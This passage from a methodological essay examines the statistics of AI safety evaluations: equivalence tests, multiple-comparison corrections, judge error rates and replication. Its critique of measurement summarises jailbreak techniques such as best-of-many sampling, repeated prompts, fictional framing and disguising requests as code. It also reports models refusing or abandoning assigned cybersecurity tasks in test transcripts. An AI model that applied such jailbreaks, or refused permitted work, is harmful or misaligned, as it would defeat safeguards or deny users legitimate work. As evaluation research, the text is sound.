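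The scaffolds were also simple versions that Gringras wrote for the trial, so the results may not carry over to commercial agents. Because each scaffold came with its own prompts, the trial can't separate the effects of scaffold structure and prompt wording.

### Equivalence and non-inferiority

A non-significant difference doesn't establish that a safety measure does no damage. Suppose a filter raises over-refusal by 0.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.4. The 95% interval runs from −0.28 to +1.28 and the p-value is 0.21, so the increase is not significant. But if the developer has decided that an increase of one point would matter, the data don't rule that out, because the interval includes it.

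An equivalence test starts from such a margin and reverses the burden of proof. The usual method, called two one-sided tests or TOST, checks whether the data rule out a true difference of +1 point or more, and then whether they rule out −1 point or less. Here the observed difference is 1.25 standard errors below the upper margin ((1 − 0.5)/0.4), which gives a p-value of 0.11. It is 3.75 standard errors above the lower margin, which gives 0.0001. Both p-values have to be below 0.05, so this filter fails. An equivalent rule is that the 90% interval must lie entirely within the margins. (It is 90% and not 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error on one side.)

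With more prompts and the same observed difference, the verdict changes:

| Standard error | 95% interval | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within 1 point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | −0.28 to 1.28 | 0.21 | −0.16 to 1.16 | Not established |
| 0.3 | −0.09 to 1.09 | 0.10 | 0.01 to 0.99 | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.11 to 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.17 to 0.83 | Yes |

In the last row, the filter increases over-refusal, but by an amount too small to matter. Gringras's results for ReAct and the critic are of this kind. The critic's effect wasn't significant in the March version (p = 0.066) but was in the October version (p = 0.017). In both versions, it was equivalent to zero within the registered margin of 2 points. The equivalence result was therefore more stable than the significance result, though it applies only to an average over very different effects.

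A non-inferiority test uses only one of the two margins. For over-refusal, this is the upper margin, because a developer needs to rule out a harmful increase but would welcome a decrease. The filter in the first row also fails this test, with the same p-value of 0.11.

The margin has to be fixed before anyone sees the data. If the developer had looked first and then chosen 1.2 points, the first row would have passed. Gringras chose 2 points as the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy. That margin may be reasonable when about 70% of answers are safe, but it would be useless for rare events. The final filter in *Constitutional Classifiers++* refused 0.05% of real traffic, so a 2-point margin would allow refusals to rise about 40-fold.

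Tests of equivalence and non-inferiority also need more data than most safety papers collect. If two systems each refuse 4% of harmless requests, it takes about 4,750 prompts per system to show with 80% power that one's refusal rate is at most one percentage point higher than the other's. If both systems are tested on the same prompts and their results differ on 2% of them, it takes about 1,240 prompts, which is still about five times as many harmless prompts as XSTest contains.

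The forum post itself makes a related mistake. It concludes that no composite safety score is reliable, based on an estimated reliability of 0.000, where 0 means that the ranking of models is all noise and 1 that it is perfectly stable. But the 95% interval ran from 0 to 0.75, so the data were also compatible with fairly good reliability. The October estimate is 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, and Gringras now says only that the question is open.

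### Eighty tests and four false positives

Suppose a paper tests ten defences on eight sets of attacks and compares each result with the undefended model, for a total of 80 tests. If none of the defences has any effect, a significance threshold of 0.05 will produce four significant results on average, and if the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 98%. In practice the ten defences share the same undefended baseline. If that baseline does unusually badly by chance, several defences can look good at once, so false positives tend to occur together.

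The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With 80 tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.000625. This keeps the chance of any false positive below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee and never finds fewer effects than Bonferroni. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/80, the second with 0.05/79 and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

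The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls something else, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results that a paper declares significant. It compares the k-th smallest p-value with 0.05 × k/80, finds the last one that passes, and accepts it along with everything above it in the ranking. Here are the six smallest p-values from an imaginary set of 80:

| Rank | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold |
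|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.00063 | 0.00063 |
| 2 | 0.0005 | 0.00063 | 0.00125 |
| 3 | 0.0015 | 0.00064 | 0.00188 |
| 4 | 0.0028 | 0.00065 | 0.00250 |
| 5 | 0.0030 | 0.00066 | 0.00313 |
| 6 | 0.0120 | 0.00067 | 0.00375 |

Two results are significant under Holm. If no later p-value passes its threshold, five are significant under Benjamini–Hochberg, including the fourth, which misses its own threshold but is included because the fifth passes. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* recommends Benjamini–Hochberg when there are many tests and the aim is to report which show an effect. That suits a first screening of defences. Holm is better when someone may deploy a defence based on a single result.

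*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) introduces a software library for comparing models statistically and tests it on a published table of nine models' scores on MMLU, which has 14,042 questions. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant (adjusted p = 0.065 for all three), including Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 0.8-point lead over GPT-4o.

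The three gaps narrowly missed significance. The published scores imply uncorrected p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03 for them and smaller values for the other 33 comparisons, so the Benjamini–Hochberg correction would have found all 36 differences significant. Chandrahas also had only the models' average scores, and so had to treat the results as unpaired. A paired test on the item-level scores would probably be more sensitive and might well have found significant differences between the neighbouring models. The re-analysis shows that leads of about one point are unreliable even with 14,042 questions, but it doesn't show that these models are equally good.

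Keeping 80% power at a corrected significance threshold of 0.000625 takes about 2.3 times as many prompts as at 0.05. Researchers can avoid much of this increase by naming a few main comparisons beforehand. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a study of guardrails, sorted 54 comparisons into four families in advance, one for each question, and applied Holm's method within each family. After correction, 24 comparisons remained significant. The paper's tables also give the uncorrected p-values, so a reader who would have grouped the comparisons differently can redo the correction.

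A correction for multiple comparisons can't account for tests that a paper leaves out. If the researchers also tried three judges and four cut-offs and reported only the best combination, the true number of tests is far higher than 80.

### A guard grid run again on new prompts

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blind, Not Weak*, tested five guard models, which screen requests before they reach the main model, against eleven attacks that disguise a request, for example as code or as text in an image. They ran each guard in front of two main models, alone, with one addition, and with both. The first addition restates the request in plain words before the guard reads it, and the second also has the guard screen the text recovered before that restatement. They tested all 30 combinations on the same 100 harmful requests and counted a request as a success for the attacker if any of the eleven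 attacks worked.

The researchers declared their families of tests and applied a Bonferroni correction within each. For attack success, eight of the ten comparisons for the second addition remained significant, and none of the ten for the first. But when they left out an attack that hides the request in code, the counts became two of ten and nine of ten. The correction reduces the risk of chance findings, but the results still depend on which attacks are included.

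They then ran the whole grid twice more on the same requests. Individual cells changed by up to 8 points for one main model and 10 for the other, with medians of 3.0 and 3.5. A gap of a few points between two guards in this grid is therefore weak evidence that one is better than the other.

Finally, Zhang and colleagues reran the grid on 100 new requests, keeping every threshold and setting the same. Of 32 comparisons between old and new requests, two had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance would produce, and neither was significant after correction. They conclude that they had not fitted the grid to its own test set.

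That conclusion is probably right, but the 32 tests are weak support for it. With 100 requests on each side and success rates near 70%, the standard error of a difference is about 6.5 points. If a cell had truly got 10 points worse on new requests, the corrected test would have detected it only about one time in 20. A Bonferroni correction is a poor fit when a researcher hopes to find no difference, because its stricter threshold makes that result easier to get. An equivalence test would have been more appropriate, though it would have needed far more requests. The direction of the effects is better evidence, since the second addition lowered attack success in all ten pairs of guard and main model on both old and new requests.

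### Thresholds tuned on test data

The rerun checked for a common error. Most filters give each request a risk score and block it if the score is above some threshold. Developers choose this threshold and also try different prompts, models and settings. If they make these choices using the same data on which they report results, the reported results are better than the filter would achieve on new data.

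The bias can be larger than expected. Suppose a developer tries 20 versions of a filter on 100 prompts, and every version has a true attack success rate of 10%. If the versions' results are independent, the best one will show a rate of about 5% on average. On new prompts, that version will average 10%. Different thresholds for the same filter give closely related results, so the bias from tuning a threshold alone is smaller.

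Researchers should tune on one set of prompts, freeze everything and report the result on another. All variants of a template should go into the same set, since otherwise the second set isn't really new. New types of attack are a harder test than new requests. Zhang and colleagues began testing four published attacks six weeks after fixing the wording of their prompts, and the first addition significantly reduced the success of those attacks in eight of ten pairs.

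### Harm, over-refusal and delay together

Changing a filter's threshold usually trades harm against over-refusal, so comparing two filters at one threshold may only show that one is stricter. Zhang and colleagues varied each guard's threshold over its whole range and found that this moved the guards along the trade-off without improving it. Researchers can account for strictness by comparing the filters' attack success at the same over-refusal rate, or by plotting both rates over all thresholds.

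A table that reported only harm would have favoured the wrong guards for many uses. With both additions and the first of the two main models, WildGuard's attack success rate fell from 77% to 43%, but its over-refusal rose from 48% to 83%. Llama Guard 3's attack success rate fell less, from 66% to 49%, but its over-refusal rose only from 29% to 36%. None of the 30 cells had both an attack success rate of 40% or less and over-refusal below 70%. Processing also took 1.9 times as long with the additions as with a guard alone.

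If one measure is at least as good on attack success, over-refusal and delay, and better on at least one of them, the choice is easy. Otherwise someone has to decide how much over-refusal and delay a reduction in harm is worth, and statistics can't determine that. A practical approach is to require in advance that the new measure produce a statistically significant reduction in attack success and pass non-inferiority tests on over-refusal and on a delay percentile such as p95.

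This rule involves three tests but needs no correction for false positives. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) explains why for online experiments, where a "guardrail metric" is any outcome that must not get worse. A measure with an unacceptable effect on over-refusal can be approved only if it passes the over-refusal test by mistake. This happens at most 5% of the time, however many other tests the measure has to pass. A correction would be necessary if passing any one of the three tests were enough.

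Requiring a measure to pass all three tests lowers statistical power. If the tests are independent and each has 80% power, a measure that truly meets all the conditions passes all three only 51% of the time. Raising that to 80% requires about 93% power in each test.

Suppose the filter from the equivalence example reduces attack success by 3.0 points (95% interval 1.2 to 4.8) and adds 40 ms to the p95 delay (upper limit 70 ms, margin 100 ms). It passes on harm and delay but fails on over-refusal, because the upper limit for the increase is 1.16 points and the margin is 1. To measure over-refusal more precisely, the laboratory needs more harmless prompts, not more attack prompts. It needs nearly twice as many harmless prompts if the observed increase stays at 0.5 points.

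## Re-analyses of published attack success rates

A gap between two attack success rates may have nothing to do with safety, even when a low p-value makes chance an unlikely explanation. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that many published comparisons of these rates have this problem, so a significance test would not make them valid. Their examples come from papers that compare jailbreaks, but papers that compare safety measures use the same rates and can make the same mistakes.

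Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. Conceptual coherence means that the two estimands, the quantities the rates are meant to estimate, are worth comparing. Measurement validity means that each published rate measures its estimand accurately. To define an estimand fully, a paper must state what counts as a harmful answer, which population of harmful goals the test prompts represent, what the attacker knows and can do, and how several attempts combine into one result per goal. They found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and leave its calculation out of their published code. A precise definition can still be useless, such as one that counts any answer containing the word "hibiscus" as harmful.

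### The best of 392 answers against one

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that a new attack succeeded on 89% of prompts against a version of Llama 2, compared with 31% for an established attack. The new attack only varied the settings that control the randomness of the answers. It produced eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 per prompt, and a scoring model picked the one most likely to count as a success. The established attack used 500 steps to optimise a piece of text to add to the prompt, then produced a single answer.

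The 89% is therefore roughly the share of prompts that succeed at least once in 392 tries, while the 31% is the share that succeed on one try. Under the formula for K attempts, a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. The attack with the 31% rate could have the higher success rate per try and still score 58 points lower in this comparison.

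Repetition is part of Huang and colleagues' method, and they could fairly argue that it is easy and shows what their attack can achieve for a real attacker. But an attacker could repeat the rival attack too. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest scoring the rival on the best of 392 of its 500 candidate texts. Even this wouldn't equalise the computing required because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, two attacks that produce the same number of answers can need very different amounts of it.

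Repeating an unaltered prompt can succeed more often than most attacks. A study of 17 attacks by Chu and colleagues allowed each attack about 50 tries per prompt but tried the unaltered prompts only once. On Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, the unaltered prompts succeeded 31% of the time. When Chouldechova and colleagues tried the same prompts 50 times each at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%. The best of the 17 attacks had scored 88%, and most were below 60%. Researchers should therefore compare an attack that gets 50 tries with 50 tries of the unaltered prompt, and test defences against both.

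The 83% may overstate how often the model did something harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues used a different judge from the original study, and a judge's false positives add up over repeated tries. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers would count 39.5% of prompts as breached after 50 tries, even if no answer were harmful. They also sampled 100 answers from Llama 2 7B for each of 50 unaltered requests, at an ordinary temperature. The success rate was 100% when judged by the keyword rule, 80% by a trained classifier and 50% by a language model given written criteria. The researchers' own informal reading put it at about 42%, which suggests that repetition alone does get past this model's refusals, but the measured rate depends on the judge.

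The number of tries can also reverse a ranking of attacks. On the open model Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues found that an attack that rewrites the request had a 64% success rate, compared with 32% for one that sets the request in a fictional story. The rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 answers per request and the story attack was allowed one. When both were allowed up to five, the story attack led by 66% to 16%. This change also cut the rewriting attack's starting points from five to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

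### Prompts that are not harmful

Attack success rates can mislead when the prompts don't ask for prohibited content. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts, ten for each of 16 categories of content that developers' usage policies restrict. In some categories, models complied with 80% to 94% of the unaltered prompts. One prompt in the adult content category asked for tips on using dating apps, which no developer forbids. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten prompts on political activities with OpenAI's policy and concluded that answering would clearly violate it in one case, arguably in seven and not in two. Chu and colleagues had presented success rates above 80% in this category as evidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 ignored the policy.

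Such prompts also distort comparisons of safety measures. A filter that blocks the question about dating apps gets credit for stopping an attack, even though the question is harmless.

Comparing categories within one test has a related problem, because nobody has checked that the prompts are equally difficult. A model may seem weaker on adult content than on hate speech only because the adult content prompts are milder. The comparison would make sense if the prompts in each category were a sample of what users send.

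### How judge errors change the rate

Suppose a share α of a system's answers is truly harmful. The judge flags some of these correctly, at its true positive rate (TPR). It also wrongly flags some of the remaining 1 − α, at its false positive rate (FPR). On average, the published rate is the sum of the two:

observed rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

For the two equally safe systems in the first section, this gives 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60 and 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. The judge's overall accuracy is the same on both, so reporting it would not have revealed the problem.

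The formula also shows why judges tend to make good safety measures look less effective than they are. If a judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%, an undefended system that gives harmful answers 60% of the time has an observed rate of 56%. Adding a filter that lowers the true rate to 1% brings the observed rate down to 5.9%, and about 85% of the answers still flagged are harmless. The published figures would therefore show less than a tenfold reduction, although the true rate fell 60-fold.

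Judges can also disagree widely about the same attack. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of eight attacks, the translation attack scored 96.0% under the keyword rule, 62.7% under the trained classifier and 2.7% under the language model. No judge was the strictest for every attack, since the story attack succeeded in 37.3% of cases under the language model but never under the classifier.

Nguyen and colleagues don't claim that any of these differences is statistically significant, because they ran the full experiment only once. With 50 requests, a rate near 50% has a standard error of 7 points, so chance could easily explain a gap of a few points between two attacks on one model, though it can't plausibly explain a 93-point gap. They also had no independent human labels for individual answers, so they couldn't estimate any judge's true or false positive rate. Some of the disagreement may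 come from different definitions of success. A persuasion attack had the highest success rate under the language model judge, at 52.7%, but its rate was 6.7% under the classifier. The same language model had written the persuasive prompts, which may have helped that attack.

### Correcting for the judge

If the judge's error rates are known, solving the formula for α gives the true rate:

true rate = (observed rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

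For the two systems above, this is 0.30/0.60 in both cases, or 50%. Epidemiologists have used the same correction for imperfect medical tests since 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to language models, with error rates estimated from answers that people have labelled. The approximate standard error of the corrected rate is

SE = √( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − α)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + α² × TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁ ) / (TPR − FPR)

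where p is the observed rate over n answers, α is the corrected rate, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of harmless and harmful answers in the labelled set.

The corrected interval is wider than the original for two reasons. Dividing by TPR − FPR magnifies every error, especially when the judge is close to guessing, because the divisor is then close to zero. The terms with m₀ and m₁ also add the uncertainty about the judge.

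Suppose a judge flags 30% of 500 answers. Its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 20%, measured on 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers labelled by people. The corrected rate is (0.30 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or 14.3%.

| Method | Estimate | 95% margin (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw judge score | 30.0% | ±4.0 |
| Corrected, error rates known exactly | 14.3% | ±5.7 |
| Corrected, error rates from 200 labels | 14.3% | ±11.2 |

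The raw interval runs from 26% to 34% and excludes the corrected estimate. Lee and colleagues simulated a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on 1,000 test answers. The raw 95% interval almost never contained the true rate, except at a few values where the judge's false positives and false negatives cancelled out. The corrected interval contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

Most of the extra width in the example comes from the FPR, because most of the answers are harmless. Lee and colleagues give a rule for dividing the labels accordingly. Here it assigns about 153 labels to harmless answers and 47 to harmful ones, which reduces the margin to ±9.8 points.

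A laboratory with 200 human labels may not need this correction. If people instead labelled a random 200 of the 500 test answers and found 14.3% harmful, the ordinary margin would be ±4.9 points without a judge. Lee and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off and found that on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to improve on human labels alone. The correction is more useful when a laboratory can reuse one labelled set for many tests, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

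### Significance tests on judge scores

Researchers often check a judge against a small set of human labels, report high agreement, and then run ordinary significance tests on the judge's scores. In Arawjo's simulations, this practice produced far too many false positives. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With pass-or-fail scores and a kappa of 0.81, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect, about 37% of tests found a difference that didn't exist, instead of the intended 5%. On five-point scales, the risk was highest at agreement between 0.80 and 0.90, probably because such a judge has little random noise, so even a small bias towards one system becomes statistically significant.

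Arawjo's software package, evalstats, corrects for this with prediction-powered inference. People label a random subset of the test answers, and the estimate is

human average on the subset + λ × (judge's average on all answers − judge's average on the subset)

The weight λ is close to 1 if the judge tracks the human labels well and close to 0 if it doesn't, so a poor judge has little effect on the estimate. In the example above, combining the 200 random human labels with the judge's scores on all 500 answers would reduce the margin only from ±4.9 to about ±4.4 points, because this judge makes many mistakes.

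In one demonstration, six language models graded 860 essays on four topics by students learning English. Their average score had a kappa of 0.66 with human grades. An ordinary test on the model scores found a significant difference between the topics (p = 0.00019), but the human grades for all 860 essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated one topic by 0.15 points on a five-point scale and underrated another by 0.06. Correcting the model scores with 30 human labels per topic raised the p-value to 0.31. Arawjo repeated the correction with 300 different random choices of essays to label, and 3.7% of them would have led to a false finding.

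Arawjo recommends having humans label at least 30 randomly chosen answers per system, and advises against using a judge if the squared correlation between its scores and the human labels is below 0.2. But 30 labels are too few when failures are rare. If 1% of a system's answers are harmful, a random sample of 30 will contain no harmful answers 74% of the time. The judge may then agree with every label, which evalstats treats as perfect accuracy, so it makes no correction. Arawjo's provisional remedy is to add two invented disagreements per system, one in each direction.

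### One judge for both systems

When the same judge scores both systems, its errors partly cancel if its true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same on both. Researchers often defend a comparison by saying that these errors cancel, but the observed gap is still the true gap multiplied by TPR − FPR. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 6, which is in the right direction but too small.

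If the judge's error rates differ between two filters, the observed failure rates can also rank the filters in the wrong order. Suppose filter A truly fails on 6% of prompts and filter B on 4%. The judge catches 90% of the harmful answers from both, but it wrongly flags 5% of A's harmless answers and 10% of B's. A's observed rate is then 10.1% and B's is 13.2%, so B looks worse even though it fails less often.

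There is good evidence that judges' error rates differ between the systems they score. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a test of one attack in which a rule-based judge gave a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%. The two judges therefore rank the models' safety in opposite orders. One possible cause is the style of the answers. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style could raise a safety judge's false negative rate, the share of harmful answers it misses, by up to 24 percentage points.

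This matters especially for refusal training and unlearning, which can change the style of every answer. A filter that only replaces some answers with a fixed refusal can't make harmful answers more common, but part of its measured improvement may come from replacing harmless answers that the judge would have flagged by mistake.

The largest human check of safety judges covered here is *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), which collected 6,642 human labels for answers from four open models under five kinds of attack. On a set of half harmful and half harmless answers, four published judges were right on average between 50% and 60% of the time. One judge's accuracy on answers to plain harmful requests was 45% for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged, which leaves out the obvious refusals, so accuracy on all answers would be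 higher. For comparisons, the differences in accuracy between attacks and between models matter more than the low average. In one comparison, the attack with the highest observed success rate had the lowest after the researchers removed the estimated false positives. Using several judges did not solve the problem, because on some requests the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

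Correcting both systems with the same error rates can widen a false gap between them. For the two equally safe systems with observed rates of 60% and 46%, the judge's average TPR is 83% and its average FPR is 23%. Applying these averages to both gives corrected rates of about 62% and 38%, which increases the gap from 14 points to 23.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same effect on real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, and a third model judged whether their answers were right. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher, but the judge was much worse at assessing its answers. The judge's TPR − FPR was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

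| Method | Gemma's lead (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw judge scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The first two estimates rank the models in the wrong order with high confidence. Prediction-powered inference ranks them correctly, but its interval still excludes the true difference. Fiedler concludes that with a judge this poor, researchers should weaken their claims instead of looking for a better formula.

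A judge can bias a comparison even when a test finds no significant difference in its accuracy between the systems. On mathematics questions, the models' true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points and the difference in the judge's TPR − FPR was not significant, yet Gemma's raw score was 4.6 points lower, with an interval that excluded zero. Scores from a shared judge are therefore weak evidence of a small gap between two safety measures, unless people have also labelled a random sample of each system's answers. For a large gap, it may be enough to calculate how much the judge's error rates would have to differ between the systems to explain it.

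### What a single failure can prove

These objections do not apply to a claim that needs no rate. If a developer says that a filter blocks every request for a certain kind of dangerous instructions, one answer containing those instructions refutes the claim, however many tries it took and however the prompts were chosen. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt this use of red teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) from their criticism. They describe it as a kind of existence proof, which can also reveal problems nobody had thought to measure. Such a finding can be more useful to an engineer than a precise rate because it identifies something to fix.

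Someone competent still has to verify the failure. People considered only about 22% of the flagged answers harmful, according to the counts in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, so a judge's verdict alone is weak evidence. But false positives matter less in this kind of search than in a comparison, because they only take time to read. A red team should prefer a judge that misses few harmful answers, even if it raises many false alarms.

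As Nguyen and colleagues note, a verified failure does not show how common the weakness is. It also doesn't show which of two filters fails less often if both have failed at least once, or refute a claim that a filter fails on fewer than one prompt in 1,000. For the most severe harms, a developer may still reasonably delay a release because of one verified failure, without waiting for an estimate of the failure rate.

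## Replication, published records and reporting rules

Independent teams can get different results from the same model on the same test. In October and November 2024, government AI safety institutes in the US, the UK and Singapore each ran the open model Llama 3.1 405B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, the official account from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, reports that their scores differed by more than five percentage points.

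### One model, three scores

All three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and had the model reason step by step. The American and Singaporean teams used the same examples.

| Team | First score | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9% | 96.2% |
| UK | 94.8% ± 0.6 | unchanged |
| US | 96.4% ± 0.5 | unchanged |

The teams shared their code and output logs and read the transcripts together to find the cause. They traced the gap to the parser, the code that extracts the final answer from the model's text, and to the limit on the model's output length. A parser that expects a different format marks correct answers as wrong, and a model that reaches the limit too early never states an answer. Fixing these faults removed about 60% of the errors in Singapore's first result.

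A significance test would not have helped. The Singaporean and American scores first differed by 6.5 points, more than six standard errors by the unpaired formula. With a p-value below one in a billion, this would have looked like a real difference between two models, even though both scores were for the same model.

The unlabelled margins in the table match one standard error for GSM8K's 1,319 questions, so 95% intervals would be about twice as wide. The final British and American scores still differ by 1.6 points, with an unpaired p-value of about 0.045. A paired test would probably give a lower p-value, because all the teams used the same questions. Some difference in set-up may therefore remain, such as the choice of worked examples.

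The teams also tested reading comprehension with SQuAD2.0, deliberately varying the prompts. The American team optimised its instructions and asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the model scored 82.7 on the F1 measure. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in the Singaporean team's test and 73.3 in the British team's. The British and American error margins were only 0.4 and 0.3 points, because a standard error calculated from one prompt doesn't include the variation between prompts. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes found it useful to report the whole distribution of scores across prompting strategies.

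These were capability tests on a single model, so they don't show how often safety results disagree between laboratories. But the same faults could easily affect a safety test. For example, if the length limit cuts off an answer before the harmful part, the judge will count the attack as a failure.

### Faults in agent transcripts

Tests of agents create more opportunities for such faults because they use more software. UK AISI, by then renamed the AI Security Institute, reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its own cybersecurity tests. A transcript records one attempt at a task, including the model's comments, its tool calls and the tools' output. Nine models from two unnamed developers had each tried 71 tasks ten times. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

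The researchers first read a sample of failed attempts on ten of the tasks. They then measured the length and make-up of all the transcripts, searched for telltale phrases, and had a language model label messages on a few tasks. They found several faults that the pass rates had hidden:

- One model, labelled B4, did almost nothing but refuse in about 30% of its attempts. It usually entered the refusal in the tool for submitting answers, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts.
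- Three other models often stopped working on a task and asked the user for help or gave the user instructions. Fewer than 75% of their messages contained a tool call.
- Two reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although the testers had set it to "high".

UK AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had refused to try. More attempts would have given a more precise pass rate, but refusals would still have counted as lack of skill.

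In a test of a safety measure, refusal may be the desired result, and the more dangerous mistake is to count a technical failure as a success for the measure. Suppose a laboratory tests whether a monitor stops an agent from stealing data, and the agent's network tool happens to break more often when the monitor is running. The agent then steals less data, and the laboratory wrongly credits the monitor.

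The evidence for B4's refusals is strong because the researchers could count the messages and match their wording. The evidence for the subtler faults is weaker because the researchers had no fixed protocol for reading transcripts and, for simplicity, treated the language model's labels as accurate.

### Which records answer which questions

Both investigations needed more than average scores. Artefacts, the published records that let others check a result, differ in what they make possible.

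| Record | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Score for each item and attempt, for both systems | Run paired tests, separate item noise from answer noise, calculate the risk over repeated attempts |
| Group labels, such as template or source passage | Calculate clustered standard errors |
| Raw outputs | Score the answers again with another judge, find parsing errors and cut-off answers |
| Judge's instructions and verdicts, with human labels | Estimate the judge's error rates for each system |
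| Start time, duration and outcome of each request | Calculate any latency percentile, check for stalls and dropped requests |
| Model versions, prompts, settings, seeds and code | Run the test again |

Item-level scores are the most useful records to publish for their size. In the earlier example of two filters tested on the same 500 prompts, the p-value depended on how many failures the filters shared, which readers could count from two columns of zeros and ones. Scores for each attempt are better than one average per item, because an average of 0.1 could come from one harmful answer in ten or from ten answers each scored 0.1.

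To detect a bad judge or a broken parser, however, outsiders need the raw outputs, as in the joint exercise, and not just the scores. If a laboratory publishes 10,000 answers, a later researcher can apply a better judge to all of them without access to the original model.

A rerun tests the whole procedure, but it will rarely reproduce every answer, even at temperature zero, so the replicator needs to know how much variation to expect. In the earlier example of a filter tested once on each of 200 prompts, the score had a standard deviation of 1.7 points between runs. Two runs of that test would differ by up to about 4.8 points 95% of the time, so a gap of three points would not count as a failed replication.

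### A minimal results table

A paper comparing two safety measures can report its main results in a small table. The table here extends the example of filters A and B with invented figures for repeated attempts, over-refusal and delay.

| Outcome | Filter A | Filter B | B minus A (95% interval) | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts breached on first attempt | 6.0% | 4.0% | −2.0 points (−3.7 to −0.3) | 500 prompts |
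| Harmful prompts breached within ten attempts | 11.0% | 9.6% | −1.4 points (−3.5 to +0.7) | 500 prompts |
| Harmless requests refused | 3.0% | 3.6% | +0.6 points (−0.1 to +1.3) | 2,000 requests |
| Added delay, p50 | 40 ms | 55 ms | +15 ms (12 to 18) | 10,000 requests |
| Added delay, p95 | 180 ms | 420 ms | +240 ms (190 to 300) | 10,000 requests |

The fourth column, which most papers omit, shows that B is probably better against a single attempt, but its advantage across ten attempts is uncertain. If the laboratory had decided in advance to accept at most one extra point of over-refusal, B would not yet have met that limit, because the interval extends beyond one point. B's long p95 delay would also rule it out for some uses.

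A few lines under the table should state how the intervals were calculated, whether any prompts share a template, which judge scored the answers, how often that judge was wrong about each filter, and how many requests timed out.

### What papers and system cards report

Few papers come close to this. Bean and colleagues found uncertainty estimates or statistical tests in only 16.0% of benchmarks, and NIST notes that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars. The 16.0% figure doesn't measure how many papers get their statistics right, since an error bar may cover only the spread between reruns or have no label, like the margins in the joint exercise.

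The checklist for the NeurIPS machine learning conference includes a question on whether a paper reports error bars or other information about statistical significance. Researchers might answer that they tested a defence on so many models and attacks that error bars are unnecessary. This argument has some merit, because a defence with no effect would have only a 1 in 512 chance of moving the attack success rate in the same direction in ten independent comparisons.

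Comparisons within one paper are rarely independent, because they usually share the same prompts, judge and undefended baseline. Results that all point in the same direction also don't show how large the effect is, or which of two defences is better when each wins on some attacks. Broad experiments already produce the data needed for error bars, which is a good reason to calculate them.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, vary in detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) complain in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that such reports often omit basic information about methods. Their example is OpenAI's report on o3, which used a published biology test but changed its questions from multiple choice to open-ended. OpenAI explained that this made the test harder and more realistic, but outsiders can follow such a change only if the report documents it well. Gringras's trial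 showed that a change of format alone can alter the ranking of models.

Anthropic's late-2026 cards give more of the necessary information. Unlike the Claude 2 card, the Claude Fable 5.1 card shows how many prompts and runs its coding refusal rate is based on. To calculate a clustered standard error, a reader would also need the refusal rate on each prompt. To make a paired comparison with an earlier model, the reader would need those per-prompt rates for both models.

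### Three sets of reporting rules

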